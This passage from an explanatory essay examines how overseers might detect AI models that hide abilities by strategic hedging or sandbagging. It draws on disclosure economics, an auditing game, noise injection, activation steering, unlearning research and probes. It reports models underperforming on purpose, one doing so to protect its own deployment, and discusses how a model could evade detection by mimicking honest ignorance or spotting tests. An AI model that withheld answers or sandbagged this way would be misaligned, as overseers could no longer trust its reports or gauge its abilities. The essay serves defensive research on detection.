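### Hedging on a whole topic

A hedge can reveal the answer if the model uses it selectively. Suppose 50 of the 100 programs from the earlier test contain a planted bypass. If the model replies "no bypass" to the 50 clean programs and "I cannot say" to the rest, then each "I cannot say" reveals a bypass. Its hedges don't reveal which programs contain one if it hedges on all 100.

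In an intermediate case, the model might hedge on 90% of the programs with a bypass and 60% of those without. The chance that a program has a bypass then rises from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.60) = 60% if the model hedges on it. An honest model could easily show this pattern too, because code with a bypass may look odd even to a model that can't work out what is wrong with it.

A model that hedges on every question about a topic behaves like one that never learned the topic. Such gaps are realistic, since a developer may deliberately remove hazardous material from the training data. But the gap needs a plausible boundary. Security overlaps with ordinary programming, and a model that never learned how programs go wrong would presumably write faulty ones. If its code consistently avoids the flaws it claims to know nothing about, the tester has good reason to doubt that the gap is real.

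### Guessing independently of the truth

If the company insists on a yes or no, a model's answers may be unrelated to the truth. The model then passes the test for below-chance scores and, if it states 50% confidence, the test for calibration too.

Here the strategy matches complete ignorance, which may be less common than it sounds, because an honest model that hedges may still have hunches. Suppose comparable honest models, when forced to guess, get 60% of their hedged questions right. Such a model would get 50 or fewer right out of 100 only about 3% of the time, so a score at chance (50%) would be mildly suspicious. But that suspicion depends entirely on the 60% figure, and an honest model with no hunches would also score at about chance.

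### Withholding among questions that are often unanswerable

The cheapest strategy for a model is to withhold only a little, among questions that honest models often can't answer either. Let u be the share of questions to which the model lacks the answer, and let w be the share of the remaining questions on which it withholds. Its hedging rate is

H = u + w(1 − u),

and the share of its hedges that are strategic is w(1 − u)/H.

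Suppose the company asks 1,000 questions. The model is ignorant on 30% of them and withholds its answers to 10% of the rest. It hedges honestly on 300 questions and strategically on 70, for a hedging rate of 37%. Strategic hedges make up 19% of its hedges (70 of 370). An honest model that is ignorant on 37% of the questions has the same hedging rate.

Even if the tester knew that H was exactly 37%, they would have one equation for two unknowns, how often the model is ignorant and how often it withholds an answer it knows. The model could be ignorant on 37% of questions and withhold nothing, be ignorant on 20% and withhold on 21% of the rest, or know every answer and withhold on 37%. The strategic share of its hedges could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

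A limit on u narrows this range. If the company knows that at least 25% of the questions are unanswerable because the relevant files were missing, then at most 12 of the 37 percentage points, or 32% of the hedges, can be strategic. To set a lower limit on the strategic share, the company would need to know that the model could answer some of the questions, which is what it was trying to find out.

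The tester can also compare questions of different difficulty. The table assumes that the model withholds on 10% of what it knows at every difficulty level, and that the tester knows the honest rate. The last column uses the same standard as before, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

| Honest hedging rate | Rate with withholding | Strategic share of hedges | Questions needed |
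|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (easy questions) | 14.5% | 66% | About 50 |
| 30% (mixed questions) | 37% | 19% | About 275 |
| 90% (very hard questions) | 91% | 1% | About 5,400 |

When a model hedges to withhold answers it knows, this is easy to notice on easy questions but very hard to notice on very hard ones. Unfortunately, hard questions are where a company has the most use for a capable model and is least likely to know how often an honest model would hedge.

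Forcing the model to guess adds some evidence. If the model above guesses at random on the 300 questions it can't answer but gives the right answer to the 70 it withheld, it gets about 220 of the 370 right. Guessing at random on all 370 would give about 185, with a standard deviation of 9.6, so 220 is 3.6 standard deviations above chance. But an honest model with hunches might also get 220 right, and a strategic model whose guesses were unrelated to the truth on all 370 questions would get about 185.

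### When silence gives a seller away

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is and may choose to say nothing about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can label a box with any true statement or leave it unlabeled, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who sees an unlabeled box should conclude that it is empty, because if it held even three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more.

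Economists call this **unraveling**, because those with the best results disclose first and the next best then follow. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclosed their grades, the silent students would average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to disclose. The remaining silent students would then average 2.45, and those above 2.45 would disclose too. This continues until silence implies the lowest possible grade.

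In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best strategy is to assume that any withheld facts are very unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If the company knew that the model had worked out whether the program contains a bypass, "I cannot say" would show that the model was withholding the answer. If the company also knew that the model would gain by hiding a bypass, but not by hiding the absence of one, the same reply would reveal that the program contains a bypass.

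Unraveling is incomplete if sellers must give something up to disclose. Suppose that labeling a box costs the seller the value of ten apples, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A seller with T apples is indifferent between labeling and silence when T − 10 equals the average number of apples in an unlabeled box, which is T/2. This gives T = 20, so sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent. Buyers still know that a silent seller is withholding a number, but they can no longer tell which one. A model also gives something up by showing skill if it expects the company to restrict it for doing so.

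### When the seller may not know

Grossman's example depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold facts that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any such facts. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also modeled investors who can't tell whether a silent manager lacks information or has bad news. With this uncertainty, managers disclose only part of what they know.

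The mathematics, which Smith sets out in full, also works for the boxes of apples. Let p be the chance that the seller doesn't know the number and has no way to prove it. A seller who does know stays silent if the number is below a threshold T. At the threshold, silence and disclosure are equally good, so T must equal the number that buyers expect from a silent seller:

T = [p × μ + (1 − p) × F(T) × m(T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)].

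Here μ is the average number of apples in all boxes, F(T) is the share of boxes with fewer than T, and m(T) is the average number in those boxes. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, μ is 50, F(T) is T/100 and m(T) is T/2. The equation then simplifies to

T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p).

Suppose a quarter of sellers don't know what is in their boxes. T is then about 33, so a third of the sellers who do know stay silent. Half of the silent sellers are honestly ignorant and have 50 apples on average, while the other half are withholding and have about 17 on average. Buyers therefore expect an unlabeled box to hold the average of these, which is about 33. T falls to 0 only if p is 0, as in Grossman's example.

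Even a little honest ignorance lets some informed sellers withhold. If only 1% of sellers don't know, T is still about 9, but nine out of ten silent sellers are then withholding, so buyers are right to be suspicious. Hedges on easy questions in the table above were also mostly strategic, but the table fixed the rate of withholding at 10%, whereas here it rises from 9% to 33% of informed sellers as ignorance becomes more common. If models responded to incentives in the same way, they would withhold more on the questions where withholding is already hardest to detect.

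An honest seller who doesn't know how many apples they have has 50 on average but is paid for only 33. An honestly ignorant model is in a similar position when an overseer discounts every hedge because some are strategic.

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove more generally that if only the sender knows whether he is informed, full disclosure is never an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by acting differently). The sender's motive determines what he withholds. A manager who only wants a high share price hides the worst news, but a manager whose interests are close to those of the investors discloses the worst news and hides moderately bad news. By analogy, a model that mostly shared the company's aims might report a catastrophic flaw and keep quiet about lesser ones. Its candor about the catastrophic flaw would then be poor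 evidence that it was candid about the others.

Later events can expose a manager who withheld information. As Jung and Kwon point out, investors may learn of bad news independently, and the manager may then release figures showing that it is less bad than they feared. The manager must already have had those figures. Similarly, if an outsider reported the bypass and the model immediately supplied details that take days to work out, the company would have good reason to think the model had already known about it.

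The analogy isn't exact, because a silent seller makes no claim, whereas "I cannot say" is false if the AI model has the answer. But as long as nobody can check the claim, it gives the company no more information than silence would. Real managers also disclose bad news more often than these disclosure models can explain, which Smith attributes to concerns such as reputation and lawsuits. The disclosure models therefore describe an incentive to stay silent, which other incentives may outweigh.

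### An auditing game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an experiment on how well people can detect abilities that a model is hiding. It ran the experiment with Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. The paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describes a refereed contest between a red team and a blue team of three or four people each. The red team supplied five models, some of which it had trained to underperform, and the blue team had to work out which ones.

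A model counted as a sandbagger only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password, which proved that it still had the ability. The harmless models could score no more than 5 points below the models the red team had started from. The red team could also give any model odd habits as distractions.

The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking exercises, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe. The blue team didn't know how the red team had trained the models. It wasn't allowed to compare them with one another, but it could compare each with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model it knew to be honest.

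To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%. The referee also had to rate the clarity of the team's evidence against each sandbagger at least 4 out of 7.

The teams first played a trial game with five simpler models. The blue team had 40 person-hours, and it caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading that model's transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless models. In the final game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internals. Before learning how well it had done, it had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the same models further.

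| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, without training access | Probability of sandbagging, with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
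| Yew | Harmless copy of the reference model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training access and two with it. After the first phase, it called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". These results don't show that the team did worse than chance, because coin tosses would get at most one of the five right 19% of the time. The team's probabilities were also likely exaggerated, since the rules rewarded values above 90%.

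### What the blue team could and couldn't see

Cedar had learned to answer like a weaker model, the small Llama model that the blue team also used as its reference. One puzzle lists a couch, four chairs and several instruments, including a clarinet, a flute and five trombones, and asks how many instruments there are. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar wrote a numbered list of eight entries, including the chairs, which it said to ignore, and answered 8. The small model made a similar list and answered 6. Cedar's mistake doesn't look deliberate, and the blue team found no suspicious behavior in any of Cedar's transcripts.

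The red team's sandbaggers in the final game were harder to detect than one in the trial game that had learned from instructions to underperform. The trial-game model scored lower but sometimes made obviously intentional errors, whereas Cedar, in the final game, matched an actual knowledge state by making the kind of errors that a real weak model makes.

Yew was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing, so its policy was certainly in the honest set. The blue team still found its behavior suspicious, for example when it repeated commands that had already failed, because the team expected a more capable model. As a result, the team was 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging but only 25% confident that Cedar was, although both behaved much like the same small model. With only one team, this gap could be partly luck, but it shows how strongly expectations can affect the way people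 read a transcript.

Automated tools had the same problem. One of them flagged Baobab, a harmless model, partly because its score of 49.9% on the science questions was so close to 50%. The tool wrongly treated this as a sign that the model was trying to look neither weak nor strong.

The blue team also looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses. An 8-point improvement on the hacking exercises helped it flag Oak correctly. But harmless models often improved by as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Different harmless models also responded to different prompts, so comparisons with the reference model were misleading.

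Probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, did better at distinguishing honest from dishonest statements. Probe scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the reference model on many of the tests. However, Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and the probes for Oak failed the blue team's own checks. The team did not trust the method enough to rely on it, though doing so would have somewhat improved its verdicts.

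In the second phase, the blue team mostly trained each model on one correct solution to a test question and looked for a jump in its score. Cedar then scored even higher than it had with the password, which convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking exercises. It trained Oak only on reasoning and programming problems, saw no improvement in Oak's hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious of it. A later analysis found that training on one hacking solution would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

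This training restored the hidden ability in every case, but harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on one group of reasoning puzzles. Oak gained 35 points from the training but only 13 with the password, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. The blue team picked the stage of training with the highest score, which probably inflated the gains of both honest and dishonest models.

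The researchers conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. A tester who only wants to see the models' full ability can train every model without knowing which ones were sandbagging. But this training requires correct solutions, and nobody has any for the password program. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a short summary for general readers, adds that outside testers don't always have access to training. It also argues that detection is still worthwhile, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

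### How much the game shows

The game can't provide detection rates because it had only ten models, one blue team and a deadline. Both final sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B, and every test had clear correct answers. The failure of the blue team's behavioral methods doesn't show that all such methods would fail, because the researchers list others they didn't try, including tests of calibration and uncertainty. Cedar and Oak gave wrong answers or failed at tasks and were not specifically trained to hedge, although the same criterion applies to hedges and errors.

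A more basic limitation is that the models underperformed because the red team trained them to, rather than by choice. They therefore resemble models with trained-in hedging more than strategic ones. In a commentary, Taylor, a member of the red team, and Bloom, the referee, suggest that the models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging, which may have made them unrealistically hard to catch. A model that has to decide when and how to underperform might do so in its chain of thought, where an overseer could read it. Questions designed to make a model incriminate itself might also work better on one that knows it is sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom mention another model, Willow, that was more likely to see itself as sandbagging, but it wasn't ready in time for the game.

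The same limitation could also have made the hidden ability unrealistically easy to recover. Training that removes reflexive underperformance may fail on a model that underperforms for a reason. The researchers thought that, without special training, the models of late 2025 probably could not reliably sandbag undetected, but they gave no firm assurance of this.

Cedar shows that a capable model can behave enough like a weaker one that a skilled team doesn't detect the difference from its outputs. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model, or that a model could discover and maintain this behavior by itself.

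There is also a good argument that a strategic model would rarely have reason to match honest ignorance everywhere, because it could then never use its knowledge where someone might notice. If it avoids restriction only so that it can use a skill later, it must eventually use that skill, and in those conversations its policy differs from an honest model's. A perfect match mainly suits a model that benefits from the silence itself, for example one whose goal is to keep the bypass undiscovered.

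This argument is convincing for a model that feigns weakness in everything, since it gives up most of the benefit of its ability. It is less convincing for a model that withholds selectively. The model in the 37% example still answers 630 of the 1,000 questions and gives up only 70 answers, which may well be the ones that matter to its goals. A model that can recognize a test also needs to match ignorance only where it is tested.

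Even if the model gives up ever using what it knows about the bypass, the company's password check is still unsafe. A low score would also mislead the company about what someone else could do with the model. One correct solution was enough to restore Cedar's abilities on a test, so someone who stole a similar model might recover its skills with very little work.

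## Changing the model to see whether hidden knowledge appears

An overseer who is allowed to modify a model can change a copy of it and see whether missing abilities appear, as a thief could with a stolen model. The theorem about identical policies doesn't rule this out, because it covers only tests of the unmodified model, and a modified model has its own policy.

A model's policy depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but different weights can give the same policy. For example, a tiny model might have two weights and multiply every input by both. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6, so the two versions always give the same output. If we add 1 to the first weight of each, one version multiplies by 3 × 3 = 9 and the other by 2 × 6 = 12, so their outputs now differ on any nonzero input.

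In general, let θ and φ be the weights of two models and let F be a change that the tester makes to both. Then

policy(θ) = policy(φ) does not imply policy(F(θ)) = policy(F(φ)).

The theorem still applies to the changed models, so if their policies also match, the tester learns nothing from the change. The tester also has to know how an honest model would respond to the change. This means identifying the policies that honest models could have afterward, which is hardly easier than identifying the original honest set.

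Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), in *Poser*, showed that the idea can work on real networks. They trained 324 pairs of language models to choose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair always behaved well, and the other misbehaved when it was unlikely to be caught. The task was to identify the misbehaving model using only scenarios in which both acted identically. They tried five strategies that involved inspecting or altering the models' internals, and one identified 98% of the misbehaving models. According to a reader's comment on *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a blog post about similar methods, the best strategy was adding noise. The company's task is harder because it has only one model and no well-behaved counterpart to compare it with.

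### A gate that noise can open

Suppose two models answer two-option questions. The informed model has the right answer to 90% of them and the wrong answer to the other 10%, but a gate in its network replaces every answer with a coin toss. The ignorant model has no answers and tosses a coin each time. Both score 50%, and their policies are identical.

The tester now adds noise that disables the gate on a random 20% of the questions. The informed model's expected score becomes

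0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.58,

while the ignorant model stays at 50%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the tester needs about 240 questions with known answers for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. On 240 questions, the ignorant model gets 120 right on average, with a standard deviation of 7.7, and the informed one gets about 139. A tester who flags scores of 133 or more meets both targets, at least approximately.

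This example leaves out the damage that noise does to everything else in the network. Let g be the share of questions on which noise opens the gate, and let k be the share on which the model's answer survives the noise. Where the answer doesn't survive, the model guesses. If the two effects are independent, the expected score is

0.50 + 0.40 × g × k.

With g = 0.20 and k = 1, this gives the 58% above. If noise destroys half of the answers, the score is only 54%, and the tester needs about 960 questions. Stronger noise opens the gate more often but destroys more answers, so an intermediate strength works best. Even then, there may be no useful strength, because the knowledge could be more fragile than the gate, so a score that stays flat under noise is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answers.

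### Experiments with noise

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that random changes to a model's weights should almost never make it much better if it is already doing its best, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform. They added a random number from a bell curve to each weight, increasing the width of the curve from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. They measured the improvement ratio, which is the best score with noise divided by the score without noise.

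Most of the sandbagging models were ordinary models instructed to answer badly. Two were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Across all models and tests, the average improvement ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models when they were not sandbagging. A simple classifier using only this ratio was correct about 96% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

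In one test, Mistral Large, a 2024 model, was told to do its best on grade-school math problems, but it also came across a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 67% of 30 problems, while two of the noisy versions solved all 30. A model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would get all of them right about 5 times in a million, so luck is an unlikely explanation even for the best of 500 versions.

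Tice and colleagues didn't need noise to discover that the model was underperforming on purpose, though. Without noise, it wrote in its chain of thought that it would answer incorrectly to protect its deployment. The two noised versions with perfect scores never mentioned the note. The noise may have disrupted a plan to underperform or just made the model overlook the reason for one, but in either case the model was able to answer correctly.

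Comparing a hedging model with models that are trying has a serious weakness, because a model with a low starting score has more room to improve. A model that starts at 80% can't have an improvement ratio above 1.25, whereas one that starts at 10% could reach 10. A suspicious hedge should be compared with an honest model that does badly, since that model also has plenty of room to improve. Taking the best of 500 scores makes the problem worse, because luck raises the best score. On 100 two-option questions, a pure guesser whose guesses changed completely each time noise was added would get about 65 right in its best run, which is 1.3 times the expected 50. A company could avoid this effect of luck by choosing the noise on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

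Later attempts have had mixed results. The student project *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the main effect on a very small model, but only for some sets of random numbers. The post on fuzzing describes adding noise to a model's activations instead of its weights. Noise helped a lot when the model had to do arithmetic without intermediate steps and had been told to answer like a toddler who can't count. It helped only moderately when the model reasoned step by step.

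The same post also describes a test of a password-locked model on 32 harder math problems. Noise made no difference when the model always gave its most probable answer. When the model sampled its answers at random, even the best of 100 noise patterns helped only slightly. Training the model on the best noisy answers didn't help much either. In a comment, another researcher reported raising a similar model's score from 3% to 23% by using an algorithm to search for a change to its activations, so random noise may just be a poor way to find the right change.

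After the auditing game, the researchers also added noise to its two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports an average improvement ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The ratio was typically about 2 for models instructed to underperform. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two of the tests, but its score also rose under noise when the prompt contained the password and the model was not sandbagging.

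Noise therefore seems much better at breaking an instruction than a trained habit, although the two password-locked models of Tice and colleagues are exceptions, with ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. This is discouraging for the password example, where nobody has instructed the model to hedge. A strategic model might also detect the noise and adapt, since *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can sometimes detect it.

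### Opening the gate on purpose

A tester who knew where in a model its knowledge was being suppressed could undo the suppression without damaging anything else. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tried this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They made the models underperform on easy science questions, either by instructing them to or by using one of three kinds of training.

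A language model computes its reply in layers, each of which reads a shared list of numbers and adds to it. Tan and colleagues recorded this list for 40 questions, once while the model answered honestly and once while it underperformed. The difference between the two averages is a direction, which they call the sandbagging axis. On new questions, they let the model underperform but reset its position along this axis to the honest average at a single layer. They score the result as

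recovery = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy when underperforming) / (honest accuracy − accuracy when underperforming).

The edit's effect depends on the layer where it is made. According to the paper, early layers write a signal to underperform onto the axis, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. If the edit comes too early, another layer may write the signal again. If it comes too late, the wrong answer has already been determined. At the right layer, the edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

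The edit failed at every layer for models with the fourth kind of underperformance, which a more aggressive training method had spread over many layers. Tan and colleagues instead inserted a stored copy of what the network computes when it reads the unlocking password, and this worked on all three models.

These results show that a real network can contain something like the gate, and that opening it can bring back nearly everything behind it. But they are of limited use to the company because both methods start from examples of the model answering honestly, and someone who can already get honest answers by typing a password has little need to change the model.

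### Relearning suppressed facts

Further training changes a model in a more directed way than adding noise does. Some of the most careful evidence on further training comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether these methods remove facts or only make them harder to extract. Nobody thinks these models are hiding anything on purpose, so they resemble the case of trained-in hedging.

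Deeb and Roger define removal using a question whose answer a model can't guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. The mutual information between the weights and the answer is then 0.

To estimate how much information remains after unlearning, the researchers took a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another and divided it into five parts. They applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). The four parts don't contain the answers to the fifth, so any large recovery has to come from information still in the weights.

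The researchers tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The facts came from its original training and included hazardous scientific knowledge and the years of major events. Retraining brought accuracy on the fifth part back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

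Two further experiments make this result more convincing. In one, Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years, then applied the same retraining to a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so the retraining had taught it very little about the answers.

They also built a model that they knew was hiding something. They first taught it the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. They then trained only the second half to conceal some people's birthdays and not others. Afterward, its accuracy was 35% on the concealed birthdays and 82% on the rest. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the concealed birthdays to 83%, so the method can work even when a model hides specific facts instead of a whole subject.

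A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays in the ordinary way and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate for two of the three methods was below 35%, not far above guessing. The birthdays may have been gone, or they may have been hidden in a way that retraining doesn't undo, which could happen if a different part of the network concealed each fact.

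*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance that unlearning had suppressed. The model is unlikely to have learned the answers from unrelated data.

### Training with a weaker supervisor

Retraining of this kind requires correct answers, and nobody at the company knows the answer to its question. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) trained a capable model to sandbag on competition math, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then tried to recover its ability without correct answers, using only weaker models as supervisors.

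The training combined two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the capable model learns to imitate solutions written by a weaker model, its supervisor. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions, and training makes the kinds that earn a high reward more likely. Imitation alone recovered nearly all of the capable model's ability when the supervisor was only moderately weaker. With a much weaker supervisor, imitation recovered less, but reinforcement learning afterwards closed the gap.

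A sandbagging model can get better by imitating a worse one. Ryd and colleagues explain that imitation disrupts the sandbagging, after which reinforcement learning can bring out the model's full performance. Reinforcement learning without imitation almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn a high reward without doing the task well.

Reinforcement learning alone may also fail because it can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. If the informed model names the bypass in one reply out of 10,000, a training round that samples 640 replies has only a 6% chance of containing at least one such reply to reward. A strategic model could lower that chance further by deliberately avoiding good answers during training, which researchers call exploration hacking.

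If a weaker model honestly replies "I cannot say" to every question about security, training the stronger model to imitate it would reinforce the hedging. The company would therefore need a supervisor that gives definite answers, even if many are wrong.

The approach also depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could tell them apart, it could perform well during training and keep sandbagging afterwards. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to rely on the model's work every day. It matters less for a single question, because the company could present the password program as another training exercise and use the model's answer. A model that is hiding this bypass in particular might still recognize the program, or hedge about bypasses in training too.

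As in the auditing game, researchers had deliberately trained the model to sandbag, so the result may not carry over to a model that sandbags without such training.

### Teaching or revealing

The main objection to all evidence from training is that the training may have taught the model the answers. Suppose a model's score on questions about security flaws rises from 50% to 80% after further training. It may have known the answers all along, or it may have learned them during the training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same before training, and that scores can rise with more data in both cases. This problem arose in the auditing game, where training on a single correct solution also raised some honest models' scores.

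This objection mostly doesn't apply to adding noise, because random numbers contain no answers. Picking the best of 500 noisy versions does add a little information, but at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

**Comparing with questions the model cannot know.** The invented birthdays provided this comparison. The company could also invent facts by tossing coins after the model was built, train the model on half of the real facts and half of the invented ones, and test it on the remaining halves. If its score rises to 80% on the real facts and stays near 50% on the invented ones, the training is unlikely to have taught it the answers. The comparison assumes that the two sets differ only in whether the model could have known them. But real facts are often related in ways that coin tosses aren't, so a model might work out some real answers from others. The tester also needs correct answers for the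 real facts.

A comparison is much harder to find for a skill, such as spotting bypasses. The blue team used a small honest model as the comparison, and a tester could likewise give an honest model and the suspect the same lesson. This assumes both learn equally fast, but a more capable model might gain more from the lesson without having hidden anything.

For some kinds of fact, the amount of training data strictly limits how much a model can learn, so measuring how little data it needs can show what it already knew. The correct answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit, so training on 20 such answers can't add more than 20 bits to what the model knows. Suppose that after this training, the model gets 90% of 1,000 other yes-or-no questions right. It then has about 0.53 bits of information per answer, or 530 bits in total, and at least 510 of those must have been in the model before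 training.

This calculation assumes that the 1,000 answers are independent of one another and that the questions don't contain the information needed to answer them. If the answers weren't independent, training could teach a short rule that produces them all. The password program violates the second assumption, because the bypass is in the code that the model reads. One good example could teach the model where to look, and a written solution also carries far more than 1 bit. For the same reason, Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding.

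Without a strict limit on training data, the tester has to judge how many examples are too many to show that the model already had the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* suggests that a latent ability may need very few examples to appear, and it develops a measure intended to distinguish latent abilities from newly learned ones. But Deeb and Roger point out that nobody has a reliable baseline, so if a model shows an ability after training on 50 examples, it isn't clear whether it had the ability before.

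**Testing on questions left out of training.** A model that has only memorized the training answers will do no better on other questions. Improvement on those questions is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the training questions don't help the model answer them. The same mechanism must also hide the answers to both sets, or training will reveal one set and leave the other hidden. The tester needs correct answers to both sets, the first for training and the second for scoring.

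The auditing game's results show that improvement on an unrelated test does not prove hiding, nor does its absence prove honesty. Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, gained 17 percentage points on the hacking exercises and 41 on tic-tac-toe after training on one science solution, but training on other tasks left Oak's hacking performance unchanged. The honest reference model also improved across tasks, gaining 10 points on puzzles whether it trained on a puzzle or a programming solution.

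### Doing without correct answers

Most of these methods need correct answers somewhere, if only to find out whether they have worked.

| Intervention | Correct answers needed? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | Yes, to measure a rise in the score | Noise breaks the gate before it destroys the knowledge |
| Resetting the sandbagging axis | Yes, to choose the layer, along with examples of honest behavior | The signal to underperform passes through one direction at one layer |
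| Retraining on some facts and testing others | Yes, for both sets | The two sets shed no light on each other, and one mechanism hides both |
| Training on unrelated data | Only to measure the result | The suppression doesn't survive general training |
| Training with a weaker supervisor | Not to train, but yes to measure the result | The model can't tell training from deployment |

The company could try any of these methods on the 100 programs where it tossed a coin to decide whether to plant a bypass. If noise or training raised the model's accuracy far more than it raised an honest model's, the company would have reason to suspect a gate. But a model that withholds only what it knows about this one program, as Oak withheld only its hacking skill, might show no unusual gain on those 100.

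Adding noise to the model can also help the company find the bypass in the program. The post on fuzzing notes that noisy answers can be useful even if most are wrong, as long as someone can recognize a correct one. Suppose the program has 400 functions, and the company asks 1,000 noisy copies of the model which one contains the bypass. If 2% of the replies reveal the hidden answer and the rest are spread evenly across the functions, the right function will come up about 22 times. Each of the others will come up between two and three times on average, and the most frequent of them about eight times. The company can then have someone read the function named most often.

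As with repeated guesses, a function's suspicious name could produce the same peak in a model that hadn't found the bypass, but the company could check one function with little effort. If the bypass is there, the company has what it needs, though it still wouldn't know whether the original model had found the bypass and not reported it, or had only a faint suspicion that the noise happened to bring out.

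## What internals and training history can add

An overseer can also leave the model as it is and examine its activations, the numbers inside its network, which can differ even between models with the same policy. But the company would have to establish three things before it could conclude from the activations that "I cannot say" was a strategic hedge:

1. The activations encode the answer, for example that the program contains a bypass.
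2. The model uses this encoding as its belief about the program.
3. Something other than low confidence causes the hedge.

Trained-in hedging can also satisfy all three steps, so the company has to find out whether the cause in step 3 is a habit or an advantage. Suppose the company is 90% confident of step 1, 70% confident of step 2 given step 1, and 50% confident that an advantage causes the hedge given both. Its confidence that the hedge is strategic is then 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 32%.

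### Reading an answer with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates one fact from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. With activations a₁, …, aₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b,

s = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

For instance, if the activations are 2 and 1, the weights are 1.5 and −1, and b is −0.5, then s is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

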